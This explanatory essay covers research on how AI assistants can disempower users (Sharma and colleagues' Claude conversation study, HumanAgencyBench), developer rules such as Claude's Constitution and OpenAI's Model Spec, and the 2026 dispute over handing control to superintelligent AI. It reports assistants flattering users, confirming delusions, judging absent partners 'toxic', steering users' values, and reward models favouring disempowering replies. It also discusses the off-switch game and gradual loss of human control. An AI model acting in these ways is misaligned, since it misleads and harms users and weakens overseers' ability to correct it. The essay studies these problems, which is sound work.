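A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. They counted actual disempowerment only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user who later said they regretted sending a message or who had acted on a false belief.

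### How often it happened

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe case | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |
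| Most common form | Flattering agreement | Verdicts on someone's character | Complete scripts to send or follow |
| Most common subject | What other people think or feel | People in the user's life | Personal relationships |
| Usual course of the conversation | Escalates | Stays much the same | Stays much the same |
| Actual disempowerment detected | 0.048% of conversations | None | 0.018% of conversations |

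Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The risk was also higher when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it. Some dependent users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

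These rates are uncertain. Claude's grades came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that figure includes conversations that a person called moderate and Claude called severe. Severe cases are also so rare that if Claude wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the apparent severe cases of distorted belief would be mistakes.

The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed the problem in the same conversation. Most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and the study had no comparison group who did so, so it cannot show how many of these regrets the assistant caused.

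Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused the rise, but it may also be that different people started sending feedback, or that users came to trust the assistant with more personal questions.

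### Does approval show a wish to defer?

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may want to defer to the assistant, or that their immediate ratings may be a poor guide to their long-term interests.

Wanting to defer can be reasonable, as it was for the Ethiopians who asked for grain because cash is easy to misuse. Someone who dreads writing to an ex-partner may want help for the same reason a politician hires a speechwriter. But people don't always prefer the assistant that does more. Most programmers in the Empower study preferred the one that wrote less.

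But people often give a rating before they know how things turned out. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A user who gave the draft a thumbs-up and an hour later regretted sending it would still count as satisfied. The men from the Cambridge-Somerville study also remembered their counsellors warmly, regardless of how the counselling had affected them.

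This matters because developers use ratings in training. They commonly collect people's choices between possible replies, train a second model to predict those choices, and reward the assistant for replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model given Anthropic-style training to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply. An assistant trained on those scores could learn to take over more than people would want on reflection, even if many of them had good reasons to defer.

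The two explanations fit different kinds of conversation. A wish to defer doesn't explain well why people approve of replies that affirm false beliefs. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" about being followed wants to know the truth, and a reply of "CONFIRMED" fails them even if they like it. When an assistant drafts a message for someone, either explanation could be right. Developers could learn more by asking users to rate the conversation again a week later, or by randomly giving some people a finished message and others questions that help them write their own.

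Even a second rating would leave out people who are affected by a conversation but not part of it. Claude sometimes called users' partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing one side of the story, and some users ended relationships based on these judgments. The partners had no chance to reply or to rate what Claude said.

### Why doing what people intend may not be enough

In 2023, Mitelut and colleagues argued that an AI system can do exactly what people intend at every step and still leave them less able to direct their own lives, because its help can change what they intend next. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want developers to treat people's long-term agency as a separate aim from following their intentions.

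Some of the Claude conversations show how this could happen. Users asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent Claude's answer with little or no change, and came back for the next line, for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them what they asked for each time, but Sharma and colleagues saw no sign that these users were learning to manage the conversation themselves. A person in that position may eventually stop considering whether to try.

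It is hard to decide which changes erode a user's agency. All useful help changes what people want to do, and a person who stops doing long division after buying a calculator has lost nothing they need. Somebody has to judge whether the new habits are good for the user. If the assistant makes that judgment and overrides the user's wishes, it is acting paternalistically to protect their agency.

### Testing assistants for agency

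In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether assistants support a person's capacity to shape their own future. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers automatically selected 500 that were realistic and varied.

| Behaviour tested | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
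|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Holds an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
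| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault on a list. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result "without directly explaining it". One assistant asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, so it kept all 10 points. Another explained the answer outright. It lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for giving no direction for further learning, so it scored zero, the minimum.

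When users asked assistants to make a major decision, Anthropic's models scored 59.5% for leaving it with the user, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Assistants typically expressed hesitation but then gave a recommendation. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. They scored 25.1% on this measure, compared with 56.2% for Meta's, and steered users with unusual priorities towards conventional ones.

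A higher score does not always mean more respect for the user. In the decision tests, the user has asked the assistant to choose and given reasons, such as stress. An assistant can earn points by refusing for the user's own good, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. In the value manipulation tests, an assistant loses points for overriding what the user wants. A single total therefore combines points for following users' wishes with points for resisting them. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a league table or a target for developers.

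People also disagree about what good support looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark some of the same replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking model's agreement with the human average was 0.58, so it was a reasonable stand-in for the group, but the group's average may not be right on questions like these.

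Each test consists of one message and one reply, so the tests cannot detect the gradual dependence that worries Mitelut and colleagues. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all from 2025. Scores changed so much between versions that the results are a weak guide to later models. Scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. Most older models hardly ever asked clarifying questions, but the newest scored between 62% and 81% on asking them.

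### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of values that it published in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith describe the behaviour the company wants and explain why. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

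**User autonomy.** Anthropic and OpenAI both want people to make decisions about their own lives. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. OpenAI has a more active aim. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it wants models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

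That aim can conflict with faithfulness to intent, such as when a user just wants the assistant to decide. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach, which suggests that the assistant should usually do as asked. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model how to handle difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

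**Unasked-for advice.** Anthropic wants Claude to mention other bugs it notices while fixing one, though it need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it should say so and then try to do it the user's way. It may also respond to signs of stress in a user who says their boss will fire them, but Askell and Carlsmith count unrequested moralising as a fault and leave Claude to judge when concern becomes lecturing.

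In its new guidance, OpenAI asks models to work out people's intentions and preferences from conversations, memories and other context. This is a form of goal inference and has the same weakness as in the grid experiments. An assistant with a long memory may guess better what someone wants, but it may also act on a preference they have dropped.

Claude should refuse to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. When it declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly. Users who know it has declined can seek help elsewhere, a choice they would lose if it secretly substituted a different result.

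Users also choose within limits that others set. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers who build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Anthropic similarly lets the businesses that use Claude make reasonable product decisions without explaining them. Users of either company's assistant are therefore somewhat like the villagers in Indonesia, whose ballot gave them real choices from a list that someone else drew up.

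**Accepting shutdown.** Askell and Carlsmith put support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical principles for now, because training might have given Claude harmful values without anyone noticing. Claude may disagree with an instruction to stop, but it should not undermine the people with proper authority to give that instruction, even if, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, Claude is confident that it is right. The rule still depends on a judgment about who has proper authority, which an ordinary user does not automatically have.

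The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that OpenAI has added a similar principle to its Model Spec, under which models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

### A rule is not evidence of behaviour

Both companies admit that their models do not always follow the rules. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the October rules and that it is exploring new training methods.

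The two studies cannot show whether models follow the current rules, because their data is older than the rules. The Claude conversations took place the month before Anthropic published its document, and HumanAgencyBench covers models from 2025 and earlier. The studies do show that the problems the rules address are real. A direct test would run a current model hundreds of times on the rules' examples, such as the disputed bug fix, and count how often it followed the rules.

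Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. Only about 0.01% of American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. More often, people asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue. This is reassuring about how people use Claude, but it does not show how Claude answered those who did ask for advice. Such requests may also have been rare because voters had already learned that Claude, by default, should keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself.

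### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about whether people should hand some of society's decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

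Supporters of handing control to AI argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with driving and say that if driverless cars are safer, people should drive far less, or not at all.

Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then make worse decisions.

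Rival executives objected to the idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

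On the day the Axios story appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern, though he considered letting it complete particular tasks different. He had mixed views on AI driving cars, designing cancer drugs and writing software, and thought some uses might need to slow down or stop. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

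His distinction works well for a single task. A passenger who takes a driverless car has agreed to hand over one journey and can drive the next day. A law against human driving would take that choice away from everyone, including people who voted against it. It therefore belongs with the questions Amodei wants people to settle democratically.

The line is harder to draw when a task affects a whole society. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment he said could derive from human values. Distributing resources is a task, but it is also much of what governments do. People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Sharma and colleagues cite an argument by Kulveit and others that as AI takes over more work in the economy and culture,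 people will find it harder to keep both in line with human values.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. HumanAgencyBench offers a rough check on the accusation. The companies' products did differ in 2025, but not in a way that clearly favours either side. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave a major decision to the user, and Meta's were the least likely to steer users away from unusual values the users already held.
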